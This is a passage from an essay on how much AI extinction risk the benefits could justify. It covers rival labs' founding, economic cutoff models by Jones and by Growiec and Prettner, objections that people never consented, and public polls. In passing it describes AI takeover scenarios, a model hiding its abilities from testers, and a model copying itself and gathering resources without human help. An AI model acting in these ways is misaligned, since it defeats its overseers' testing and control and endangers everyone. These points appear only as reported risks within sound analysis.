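The industry's history gives critics their best reason to doubt the argument. OpenAI began as "a kind of counterweight to Google and DeepMind" (Fortune, 2020). In 2021 Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reports that he wanted to build a more trusted model, and Semafor's sources say that the founders thought OpenAI wasn't paying enough attention to safety. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, set up xAI in 2023 as an alternative to OpenAI and Google. In 2024 OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left and founded Safe Superintelligence.

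The people behind each new company believed that they could be trusted, unlike the existing developers. They may have been right about the existing developers every time. But in less than ten years, people who thought the race was too dangerous to leave to others had added at least four competitors to it.

Honest mistakes could produce this pattern. Suppose that ten groups are thinking of starting an AI company, and that each would raise the risk of extinction by one percentage point. None of them knows this, so each estimates its effect, and the estimates scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of three points. Each group then has about a 37% chance of concluding that it would lower the risk. On average, about four of the ten will go ahead, and if their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does is 99%. Nick Bostrom and two colleagues named this the unilateralist's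 curse. When anyone can act alone, the people who act tend to be those who have overestimated the good they will do. Money and ambition would make the estimates more optimistic still.

The usual remedy is to give weight to the judgment of people who considered the same choice and decided against acting. Somebody in Tallinn's position should count Wei Dai's refusal as evidence, along with the views of safety researchers who would not join a company like Anthropic.

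Altman praised Anthropic's founders when Loizos asked him about the company in 2023, and said that "multiple AGIs in the world I think is better than one". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Having several such systems, like OpenAI's original plan to share AI widely, guards against a monopoly but not against an accident. Altman also limited his praise of competition to the period before AGI arrives.

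### How to tell whether joining helps

Nobody can observe a world in which Anthropic or OpenAI never existed, but it would count against either company if its actions led rivals to launch earlier or shorten their safety tests. OpenAI's ChatGPT evidently made Google, which had been more cautious, hurry. In January 2023, Loizos mentioned that Google had told its staff its own chatbot was too imperfect to release and could harm the company's reputation. Altman replied that he hoped people would hold Google to that "when they launch something anyway". Google announced its chatbot, Bard, within weeks.

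If a company's example made its rivals more careful, that would be evidence in its favor. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied the training and release of more capable models to stricter safeguards. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. This looks like imitation, but the British government was also pressing companies for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023, so the others might have written them anyway. xAI later launched Grok 4 without a safety report, which shows that not every company follows such examples.

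The number of safety discoveries is a limited measure of progress on safety, because the same research often makes AI more capable. Altman told Loizos that capabilities work and alignment work are "almost the same thing", which he found encouraging because progress on one brings progress on the other. Tallinn made the same observation to Hsu but saw it as a problem. He called safety research a double-edged sword because companies quickly use its findings to build more powerful systems. A better measure would be whether safety methods are catching up with capabilities, but that is much harder to judge than the number of papers.

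Internal records, such as emails and meeting notes, would help most. They could show why a rival changed its schedule, how long a finished model waited for testing, and whether a company's founders and investors would have gone to a less careful competitor if the company had not existed. Outsiders rarely see them except in lawsuits.

A leader's attitude to regulation is easier to observe. It shows whether rivals are the real reason for carrying on, since a law that binds everyone removes the excuse that others will go ahead, but it doesn't show whether joining raised the risk. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test for catastrophic risks and be able to shut the models down. Musk said California should probably pass it. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after getting some, wrote that the benefits likely outweighed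 the costs. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

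## 2023 to 2025: Calculations of how much extinction risk the benefits could justify

Amodei and Musk gave odds of catastrophe without saying what odds would make them stop. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, named a limit in *Should GPT exist?*, an essay he wrote in February 2023 while working at OpenAI. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

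Aaronson arrived at the 2% by introspection rather than calculation, and gave "curiosity and wonder" as his reason. For a million years, he observed, humans and their close relatives had been the only things on Earth capable of intelligent conversation, and now GPT was too. If it kept improving, he thought, a later version might explain quantum gravity, what came before the Big Bang, or why there is anything at all. He would accept some risk of human extinction to get those answers, though not if everyone were certain to die immediately afterward.

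By the break-even formula, a risk-neutral person who accepts a 2% risk thinks the answers would make the world about 2% better. With eight billion people alive, that risk amounts to 160 million expected deaths. One reader doubted in the comments that the answers were worth anything, because the point of such puzzles is to solve them, and people could only gape at a machine's solutions. Aaronson's 2% was for knowledge alone. He could consistently have accepted a higher risk for knowledge and cured diseases together, but he didn't say how much higher.

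Another reader called the essay inconsistent, arguing that nobody could reasonably put the chance of doom below 30%. But Aaronson gave no p(doom) in the essay, and he distrusts detailed predictions about AI, whether optimistic or pessimistic. He was defending the narrower claim that GPT and similar models should exist "for now". A hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT, and as far as he knew it had killed nobody. He therefore stated how much risk he would accept, but not whether he expected OpenAI's later models to stay within that limit.

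He also worried about the dangers of a world without AI. He had long been pessimistic about climate change, war and the survival of democracy, and wanted to see whether AI could help. He compared AI's opponents to the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, certain they were saving the world, and who in his view made it more dependent on fossil fuels.

Aaronson put no number on this benefit, but it alone could justify a risk above his 2% limit. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) takes estimates of this century's other man-made dangers from the philosopher Toby Ord: 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen technologies and 1 in 50 for the rest. These total about 8%, compared with 10% for AI. Humanity would face only the 10% if superintelligence came first and removed the others, but nearly 18% in total if it came last. By the same reasoning,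 Aaronson's limit would rise from 2% to about 10% if AI were certain to remove the other 8%.

That certainty is a strong assumption. The paper's own objection is that if AI arrives early, there is less time to make it safe. On these figures, hurrying is a mistake if it raises the risk from AI above 18%. Growiec and Prettner add that AI could make the other dangers worse, for example by designing pathogens.

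Aaronson's job gave him some reason to want GPT to exist, but he was not one of the people deciding what OpenAI released. Filan (2023), who interviewed him that April, introduced him as a visiting scientist spending a year there on the theory of AI safety. His main project was a way to mark AI-written text so that people could detect it. He wrote that his colleagues disagreed with shutting everything down, but that none of them sneered at the idea. The 2% he confessed to was his own limit and is not evidence of OpenAI's, if it had one.

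### Jones starts from the price of a year of life

The economist Charles Jones tried to derive an acceptable extinction risk from the value people already put on staying alive. According to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), where he is a senior fellow, he began with a rough calculation out of curiosity and was surprised by the result.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) values preventing one death at about $10 million, a standard American figure. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that makes each year of life worth $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 of goods and services a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption.

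Jones considers an advanced AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% each year it runs, with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He made up the 1% and chose 10% as a generous figure for AI's benefits, since American growth has averaged about 2% a year for 150 years. Running the AI for another year makes every later year 10% richer but carries a 1% chance of losing all of those years. Because each of those years is worth six years' consumption, the expected loss is 6%. This is less than the 10% gain, so under these assumptions society should keep running the AI.

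Society shouldn't run the AI forever, because life becomes more valuable as people get richer. Once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, the expected loss from a 1% annual risk equals the gain from growth, and society should switch the AI off. If the risk is 2% a year, the expected loss at the start is already 12% of a year's consumption, more than the growth adds, so society should never switch it on. Jones acknowledges that nobody knows whether the risk is closer to 1% or 2%.

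How long it takes to reach that point depends on how quickly people tire of extra wealth. Economists describe this with a utility function, a formula that turns a year's consumption into a number for how good the year is. Its curvature, γ, measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average, and being dead counts as 0, two of Jones's versions are:

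Curvature 1 (logarithmic): u = 6 + ln c

Curvature 2: u = 7 − 1/c

Both give today's average American a 6, but they part company as people get richer.

| Consumption compared with today | Value of a year, curvature 1 | Value of a year, curvature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 6 | 6 |
| 2 times | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 10 times | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 55 times | 10 | 6.98 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 7 |

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, however rich people already are. At a curvature of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and no amount of consumption can raise the utility of a year of life above 7.

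With logarithmic utility and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, society should run the AI for 40 years, until people would be 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction over that period. At curvature 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people would be 57% richer and the total risk would be about 4%. At curvature 3, it should stop after less than two and a half years.

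### One cutoff worked out in full

Jones's second version is closer to how people usually talk about p(doom). Switching on the AI carries a one-time chance of extinction, and if people survive, their consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. The cutoff is the highest chance of extinction at which switching it on is still worthwhile.

To add up the years, Jones discounts the future by 1% a year after allowing for births, and assumes that 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. Later years therefore shrink in importance by 2% a year in total. At curvature 2, the value of the whole future is

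W = 7/r − 1/(r + g),

where r is the rate at which later years shrink in importance and g is the growth rate. The first term is what the future would be worth if everyone were infinitely rich. The second subtracts what they lose by not being.

Without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325

With AI, if people survive: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7

Cutoff: 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%

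This is the break-even formula with k equal to 341.7/325, or about 1.05. Growth of 10% a year makes the future only 5% better, because ordinary growth would bring most of the same benefit later. Even infinite wealth tomorrow would raise the total to only 350 and the cutoff to only 7.1%.

If AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years, r falls from 2% to 1.5%, the value of the future if people survive becomes 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458, and the cutoff rises to 29%. Nearly all of that comes from the longer lives. With the death rate halved and growth still at an ordinary 2%, the cutoff would be 26%.

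Extra consumption is a weak reason to gamble because it improves years that are already good. At least when utility has a curvature of 2, an average American life already has most of the value that money can add, so the gamble risks all of that value for a chance at the small remainder. Extra years of life can justify more risk because each is worth about as much as a year lost by dying. The prospect of living two hundred years can therefore make up for a sizeable chance of losing a hundred. Jones makes this point by saying that deaths avoided and extinction risk are "in the same units".

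| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If the utility function has a curvature of 1 or less, infinite wealth justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing, and it is a good reason to distrust logarithmic utility (a curvature of 1) here, even though the formula works well enough for everyday amounts of money.

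The cutoff also depends on how much a person consumes. At curvature 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a risk of up to 10% for faster growth alone, someone who consumes twice the average up to 2.4%, and someone who consumes ten times the average only about 0.5%. Poor people have much more to gain from growth, provided it reaches them. By this reasoning, the billionaires who own AI companies should be among the most cautious people.

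### Growiec and Prettner's much lower limit

Growiec and Prettner consider the same question from the viewpoint of an imaginary planner who wants the best for humanity. In their scenario without an AI takeover, people keep making the important decisions and the economy grows by 1.75% a year. If an AI that shares human goals takes over, growth could reach 30% a year, roughly the pace at which computing power has increased.

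They list several ways in which a takeover could go wrong. The AI might not care about people, or it might pursue a target that leaves out something people need, such as fresh water, or includes something lethal. It might start out well but let the side effects of rapid growth build up. It might also stop working after people had forgotten how to live without it. The calculations depend on when extinction happens rather than on how it happens.

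Their baseline assumes a curvature of 1.5 (which they consider realistic), a discount rate of 3%, and 30% growth under AI. On those assumptions, the planner should develop AI only in the following cases.

| Kind of extinction risk | When to develop AI |
|---|---|
| Extinction is certain, at a known date | If it comes at least 196 years after the takeover |
| A single chance of extinction at the takeover | If the chance is below 0.28% |
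| A 0.003% chance at the takeover, and a chance that the AI goes wrong 50 years later | If the later chance is below 1.2% |
| A yearly risk that keeps rising with consumption | Never |

One passage in the paper gives the second limit as 0.0028%, but that is a slip, and the paper's own results give 0.28%.

The acceptable risk again depends heavily on the curvature of the utility function. With logarithmic utility, the planner would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction, but at a curvature of 2, only about a 1 in 87,000 chance. Jones's cutoffs also fall steeply as curvature increases, but by much less.

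Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive. Their published cutoffs are consistent with present-day consumption of about 47,000 times that minimum, which would mean a person could survive on about a dollar a year. At that level, with a curvature of 1.5, people already have more than 99% of the well-being that consumption can provide, so AI could hardly improve their lives further. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or over $17 million at the American average, compared with Jones's figure of $250,000.

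Substituting Jones's value of life into the baseline, with everything else unchanged, raises the limit from 0.28% to about 16%. Setting the survival minimum at about $1,000 a year, one forty-seventh of present consumption, gives a limit of about 9%. Growiec and Prettner's warning that a planner would build AI only if it were almost completely safe therefore depends heavily on this one choice of scale. The 0.28% limit is much too precise to use as a guide.

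Their best-known result holds up better. A planner compares a risky AI with a perfectly safe one, and they calculate how much less people could consume under the safe one before the two were equally good. If the risky AI has a 10% chance of causing immediate extinction, the answer is 87.5% less, every year, forever. They use logarithmic utility because at higher curvatures the planner would either refuse to build AI or give up almost everything.

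The planner would give up seven eighths of consumption to avoid the 10% risk. Because this economy grows by 30% a year, consumption would return to its starting level in about seven years. Using Jones's value of life instead lowers the sacrifice only to about 80% of consumption. With the same logarithmic utility, the planner would still accept the 10% risk, and even a 45% risk, if the only alternative were to do without AI. Someone willing to take the gamble should still give up a very large share of consumption to make it safer.

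### How much to spend on lowering the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per person in the United States. He calculates that this could justify spending 5% of national output every year if the risk falls within the next two decades, depending on how much the spending reduces it. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. As a precedent, he cites the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of output to address a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

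Actual spending was tiny by comparison. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that people spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has surely grown since, but 1% of American output is roughly $300 billion.

However, people who take the danger seriously may not be the first to pay for safety. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that believing in extinction makes people impatient. Having children who will outlive them can soften the prospect of parents' own deaths, but not the prospect of extinction. If people might have no future, it makes sense for them to enjoy the present and invest less in anything whose benefits come later, including safety.

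Their argument explains half measures better than it justifies inaction. If the risk of extinction is 2% a year, humanity can expect to last about 50 years. Cutting the risk to 1% adds 50 years, and cutting it again to 0.5% adds another 100, though the second cut is only half as large. Each equal reduction in risk is therefore worth more than the one before, and people who would gain little from a small reduction might gain a great deal from a large one.

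Some economists have argued that faster growth could bring safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which societies spend more on protecting themselves as they get richer. Faster growth raises the yearly risk but shortens the dangerous period. For example, a yearly risk of 0.1% over 100 years adds up to about 9.5%, while 0.15% over 50 years adds up to about 7.2%. But the model works only if people spend their new wealth on safety, and the figures for AI safety spending so far aren't encouraging.

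### The developers' odds against the limits

Amodei's estimates run from 10% to 25% and Musk's from 10% to 20%. Growiec and Prettner also cite a range of 5% to 50% from Shane Legg, the chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind. That range is wide enough to include most of the limits below.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk | Is 10% tolerable? | Is 25% tolerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner's baseline | 0.28% | No | No |
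| Aaronson, for answers alone | 2% | No | No |
| Jones, curvature 2, 10% growth | 4.9% | No | No |
| Jones, curvature 2, infinite wealth | 7.1% | No | No |
| Growiec and Prettner's baseline with Jones's value of life | 16% | Yes | No |
| Jones, curvature 2, 10% growth and lives twice as long | 29% | Yes | Yes |
| Jones, curvature just above 1, 10% growth | 35% | Yes | Yes |
| Growiec and Prettner, logarithmic utility | 45% | Yes | Yes |

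A 25% risk of extinction is tolerable only if the value of extra wealth declines very slowly as people get richer, or if AI greatly lengthens their lives. Musk mostly describes success as wealth. If the utility function has a curvature of 2, even infinite wealth wouldn't justify the lowest extinction risk he has given. His claim that the good outcome outweighs the bad therefore holds only if the curvature is lower or AI brings a benefit he talks about less.

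Amodei hopes for a doubled lifespan, which is the benefit Jones assumes in the 29% case. But Amodei expects most of these medical advances to arrive eventually even without AI, whereas Jones assumes they never would. Jones's cutoff falls from 29% to about 20% if the death rate would halve anyway after 50 years, and to about 15% if it would halve after 30 years, both below Amodei's 25%.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to both men, because their odds may include catastrophes that leave survivors, while the cutoffs assume that every catastrophe kills everyone. The comparison also matters more for Musk than for Amodei, whose company relies on the counterfactual argument rather than on the size of the benefits.

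### What the calculations assume

All of these models assume a single planner who decides for everyone, with one attitude to risk and one discount rate. Growiec and Prettner doubt that this is realistic. They expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to make the decision, and think such people are unusually unafraid of existential risk or feel forced by competition to take it. If so, these leaders are more willing to take the risk than the average person, whereas Jones's model implies that their wealth should make them more careful. They may also want fame or a place in history, which consumption figures don't measure. Like the break-even formula, the models also leave out whether people consent to the risk, and each cutoff applies to only one gamble.

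Future generations count only through the discount rate, which explains the odd result that Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept certain extinction in 196 years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, everything after that date makes up just 0.28% of the value of the future, so the planner treats losing it as equivalent to a 0.28% chance of everyone dying today.

Giving the future more weight can make the planner more or less cautious. In Jones's model with curvature 2 and infinite wealth, a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because there is more future to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so when fewer people die the population grows faster forever, and the extra people eventually outweigh almost any danger to those alive now. The 91% figure therefore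 depends on the view that creating more people makes up for killing existing ones.

Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. He acknowledges that many people feel otherwise and would want lower limits on the risk. If a tenth of the population died, the survivors could have children and rebuild, and it seems strange to give that no weight.

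The models take the probability of extinction as known, but nobody knows it. For a single choice that can't be postponed, a planner who thinks 1% and 19% are equally likely can use the average, 10%. The uncertainty matters more if research could show which figure is right. In Jones's case with curvature 2 and 10% growth, never building AI is worth 325 and building it at an average risk of 10% is worth 307.5, so the planner should refuse. Learning the risk first would raise the expected value from 325 to about 331.6, because the planner would build if the risk was 1% and refuse if it was 19%.

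Most of these calculations compare building AI now with never building it. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* (2024) added the option of a pause and 2% growth when the AI is off to Jones's first model. In one case, that growth alone cut the ideal time for running the AI from 37 years to 15. A six-month pause that lowered the yearly risk from 1% to 0.9% or 0.95% raised the value of the future by up to 3.3% in some cases and slightly reduced it in others. Houlden found that longer pauses were seldom worthwhile, but in August 2025 he reported an error in the code, and the corrected version identifies worthwhile pauses that the original missed.

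The case for waiting is even stronger in Jones's second version, where the whole risk comes at once. With curvature 2 and 10% growth, delaying AI by ten years is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from 4% to below about 2.9%. Longer lives from AI would weaken the case for delay slightly, because people die while they wait. If AI would double life expectancy and the risk today is 20%, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it brings the risk below about 17%. Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper analyzes the timing in much more detail for people who are alive now.

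Slowing AI development, a milder option than stopping it, may gain less time than its supporters hope. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assumes that the resources for AI research keep growing. Its equations imply that halving the share devoted to research delays any given milestone by less than the time those resources take to double. If they double every year, developers who halved their effort would gain less than a year to make AI safer.

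## 2023 to 2026: The objection that the people at risk never agreed

In the economists' models, one planner decides for everybody. But a handful of companies actually decide how fast to build advanced AI, and nobody has asked the billions of people who would die in a catastrophe whether they accept the risk. Critics can make this objection without showing that the gamble is a bad one. A surgeon may be right that an operation is worth the danger, but still shouldn't perform it on a patient who hasn't agreed.

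### Russian roulette and a taxi ride

The comparison with Russian roulette goes back at least to August 2023, when Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy published *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*. They complained that companies like OpenAI had released products without having to show they were safe, and argued that the burden of proof should be on the companies. A revolver with one bullet in six chambers fires about 17% of the time, which is within the ranges that Musk and Amodei have given. Yampolskiy puts the risk far higher and thinks catastrophe is nearly certain.

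Stuart Russell has since made the comparison repeatedly, though in September 2023 he was using milder ones. Fortune (2023) reported that he asked an audience whether they would board a plane nobody had tested, and told them that even sandwiches were much more regulated than AI. In December 2025 he gave a long podcast interview, The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025). TeamDay's *Stuart Russell* quotes him as saying of the heads of AI companies, "They are playing Russian roulette with every human being on Earth, without our permission."

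Two months later, at a summit in New Delhi, Russell blamed governments instead. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, quotes him as calling it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies do this. His earlier objection, that companies were acting without permission, implies that they need it from the people they endanger. A government could in principle meet the later objection by examining the danger and licensing it.

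The comparison to Russian roulette is unfair to developers because it leaves out AI's potential benefits, such as curing cancer. But it also understates the consent problem, because a roulette player normally risks only his own life, while the extinction risk from AI also falls on people who never agreed to it.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström imagines sitting in a taxi with his two closest relatives as a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks whether they should try to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström then compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was about to decide whether to release GPT-5 (OpenAI released it the day after the paper's date), and finds three differences. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance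 that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe. Vastly more is at stake, for good and ill. And the driver asks his passengers, whereas Altman has sought permission from few or none of the eight billion people concerned. Häggström thinks each difference gives Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

His second difference is doubtful. A passenger with 40 years left to live who accepts a 1% chance of death loses 146 days of life on average, about 42,000 times the five minutes saved. A developer who expects AI to add decades to people's lives is offering a far better bargain than the driver. Multiplying both the gain and the loss by eight billion doesn't change the ratio between them.

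The example works better if the passengers have more to gain. Suppose the taxi is carrying a medicine that will give each of them another 20 years, but it will spoil unless the driver jumps the bridge. A 1% risk might then be well worth taking. The driver would still have to ask the passengers, who are sitting right behind him, because the lives at risk are theirs.

### What could count as agreement

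Nobody can live without putting others at some risk. Häggström points out that crossing a street has a tiny chance of leading to global disaster, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. A rule against imposing any risk without permission would forbid nearly everything, so people who object to the AI gamble need to explain which risks require permission and what form that permission should take.

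Medicine has the strictest standard of consent, under which a doctor explains a treatment and its dangers and the patient may refuse. Häggström doubts that this standard can extend to large engineering projects, drawing on a 2006 argument by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If everyone affected has a veto, a project that affects many people will hardly ever go ahead. If they don't, Hansson thinks it is wrong to call the arrangement informed consent. AI puts eight billion people at risk, so even if only one in a million objected, there would be 8,000 vetoes, and one would be enough to stop it. A single objector could also keep a dying person from a cure without that person's consent.

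AI companies would fail the medical standard even without the veto, because they cannot tell people what the risk is. Häggström distrusts companies' pre-release safety tests because no finite set of tests covers everything users will do with a model, and a sufficiently capable model might hide its abilities from the testers. The testers also have to use the model before they know it is safe. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources without human help, and called for more research. Häggström likens this passage to the end of the 1946 report on igniting the atmosphere.

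A second kind, hypothetical consent, is what people would agree to if they were properly informed and asked. Doctors rely on it when a patient arrives unconscious. A developer could similarly argue that any sensible person would run some risk to end disease and poverty. One reader of Häggström's blog told him that they would "absolutely" accept a 1% risk of extinction for the chance that everyone lives a good life of 1,000 years, and would seriously consider 20%. Häggström replied that most ordinary people he knows would find the calculation crazy, and that "at the very least they should be asked for permission". The reader warned him not to take the result of a referendum for granted, and added that most decisions in history were made without a vote.

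Both of them may be right about the people they know. But if informed, sensible people disagree, a company can't claim hypothetical consent from everyone, because there is no single answer they would all give. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin also objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, since people aren't bound by terms merely because they would have accepted them. Emergency doctors have to guess what a patient would agree to because the patient can't speak, but the public can say whether it agrees.

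Compensation is another way to justify imposing a risk, and governments use it when they build a road through somebody's farm. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate, so a company would have to pay in advance. At the $10 million that Jones uses as the value of an American life, a 10% chance of death is worth about $1 million. Paying that sum to 340 million Americans would cost $340 trillion, more than eleven years of the country's output, and would leave out the other 96% of humanity. The benefits of AI, which companies could describe as the payment, would arrive only if the gamble succeeds, and no developer has guaranteed a share to the people who bear the danger.

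That leaves collective consent, in which a legitimate public decision authorizes the risk on everyone's behalf. Societies accept dams and power stations this way, although some residents object. Häggström thinks AI companies need this kind of consent, and that getting it would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaign and voters understood the risk. In August 2025 he wrote that "we have none of this".

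AI companies can reply that elected governments have heard the warnings and let the work continue. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump, whom voters elected, has resisted a slowdown on the ground that China would gain an advantage. This is the developers' best claim to consent, but it is weak. Not forbidding something is different from authorizing it, and few Americans can have based their 2024 votes on extinction risk from AI. American voters are also a small fraction of the people in danger. Even in a vote of all humanity, 51% could expose the other 49% to a risk of death that they had rejected. A low cap on the risk, or a requirement for a large majority, would protect that minority better than a simple majority vote.

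### Does using AI amount to agreeing?

Some people reply that the public has already shown its approval by subscribing to AI products. Pew Research Center found in *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) that roughly one in four American adults use an AI chatbot every day, and that chatbot use had risen substantially since 2024. But more respondents expected AI's effects on them and on society to be bad than good.

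Customers can consent only to dangers they know about. When the polling firm Public First asked Americans about superintelligence, 44% said they had not known that leading AI companies were trying to build it, and only 23% thought trying was a good idea. Someone who pays for AI help with spreadsheets has agreed to the risks of that product, but this is weak evidence that they have also agreed to the risks of a much more powerful system the company hopes to build later.

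A person who never agreed to the risk also can't escape it. In the eighteenth century, David Hume answered philosophers who held that people consent to a government by remaining in the country. He wrote that one might as well say a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority because he doesn't leap into the ocean. A person who cancels his ChatGPT subscription is worse placed than Hume's passenger, because he faces the same danger of extinction as before, as does a farmer who never had a subscription.

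Subscriptions help pay for the next model. Customers who know this may bear a little responsibility for that model's effects, but they cannot consent on behalf of people who have never used AI.

### A small risk, many times over

Even if a legitimate vote approved a limit on extinction risk, voters would need to know whether it covered one model or AI development as a whole. Häggström illustrates the problem with Aaronson's Faust parameter of 2%. If a 2% risk of extinction is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably also acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and "after a few dozen releases" humanity is more likely to be extinct than alive.

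If each release carries a risk p, the chance of surviving n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 2% per release, that chance is 50.3% after 34 releases and 49.3% after 35.

| Risk per release | Survival after 35 releases | Survival after 100 releases | First release at which survival falls below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49% | 13% | 35th |
| 1% | 70% | 37% | 69th |
| 0.1% | 97% | 90% | 693rd |

If developers together release ten important models a year, they will release 35 in three and a half years. To keep the total risk over that period to 2%, the risk from each model would have to be no more than about 1 in 1,700.

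The formula assumes that every release carries a new 2% risk, however safely the earlier ones went. This is probably wrong, because companies train their models in similar ways, so the models are likely to be safe or dangerous for the same reasons. Suppose there is a 20% chance that current methods are unsound, in which case each release has a 10% chance of causing extinction, and an 80% chance that they are sound and no release is dangerous. The first release still carries a 2% risk, but the chance of surviving 35 releases is about 80%, compared with 49% under the formula, because most of the risk depends on whether the shared methods are sound. If there were instead a 2% chance that the methods were certain to cause extinction at the first release and a 98% chance that they were completely safe, the total risk would stay at 2% however many releases followed.

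Other considerations make the formula too optimistic. Later models are more capable than earlier ones and may well be more dangerous, so a run of harmless releases offers limited reassurance. Even if each release carried the same independent risk, people would survive 35 releases about half the time, and only survivors could observe that harmless record.

The number 35 is therefore not much use as a forecast, but Häggström's warning about limits still holds, and it applies to companies as well as to models. Five developers who each kept their own total risk to 2% would together expose the world to a risk of nearly 10% if their risks were independent. Even a developer who conscientiously sets a private limit is adding to a total that other developers also add to. Somebody has to limit that total for all of them, which is another argument for a collective decision.

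### What the public would accept

Pollsters have rarely asked whether people would accept a risk of catastrophe in return for AI's benefits. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians that did. Half of them would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. 80% supported a ten-year delay in advanced AI if it would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay.

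The respondents who refused were much more cautious than an expected-value calculation would justify. For someone with 40 years left, another 20 multiplies remaining life by 1.5, so k is 1.5 and the break-even risk is 33%, before counting any climate benefits. These respondents may dislike gambling with everyone's lives, may have been thinking of their children, or may not have believed that AI would deliver the benefits described in the question. The other half evidently did not rule out a 1% risk, so the survey doesn't show a public united against any gamble. It suggests that few Australians would agree to Amodei's 25%, although "catastrophe" in the survey need not mean extinction.

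American polls have mostly asked whether to build superintelligence, without giving a probability of extinction. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports on an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, who read short definitions and answered questions about benefits and risks. Some 64% thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, or that nobody should until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. Respondents' highest-rated reasons against it concerned extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* puts the share who would never allow it at 30%.

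The institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, and its president, Max Tegmark, overstated the result when he announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure includes everyone who didn't choose the fastest option. About 31% of respondents chose neither that option nor some kind of ban, and some of them may be content with a fairly fast pace.

Independent pollsters have found similar unease with a vaguer question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults between September 24 and 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was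 developing too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same share, 63%, in February 2026, while 19% were content with the pace and 2% wanted it faster.

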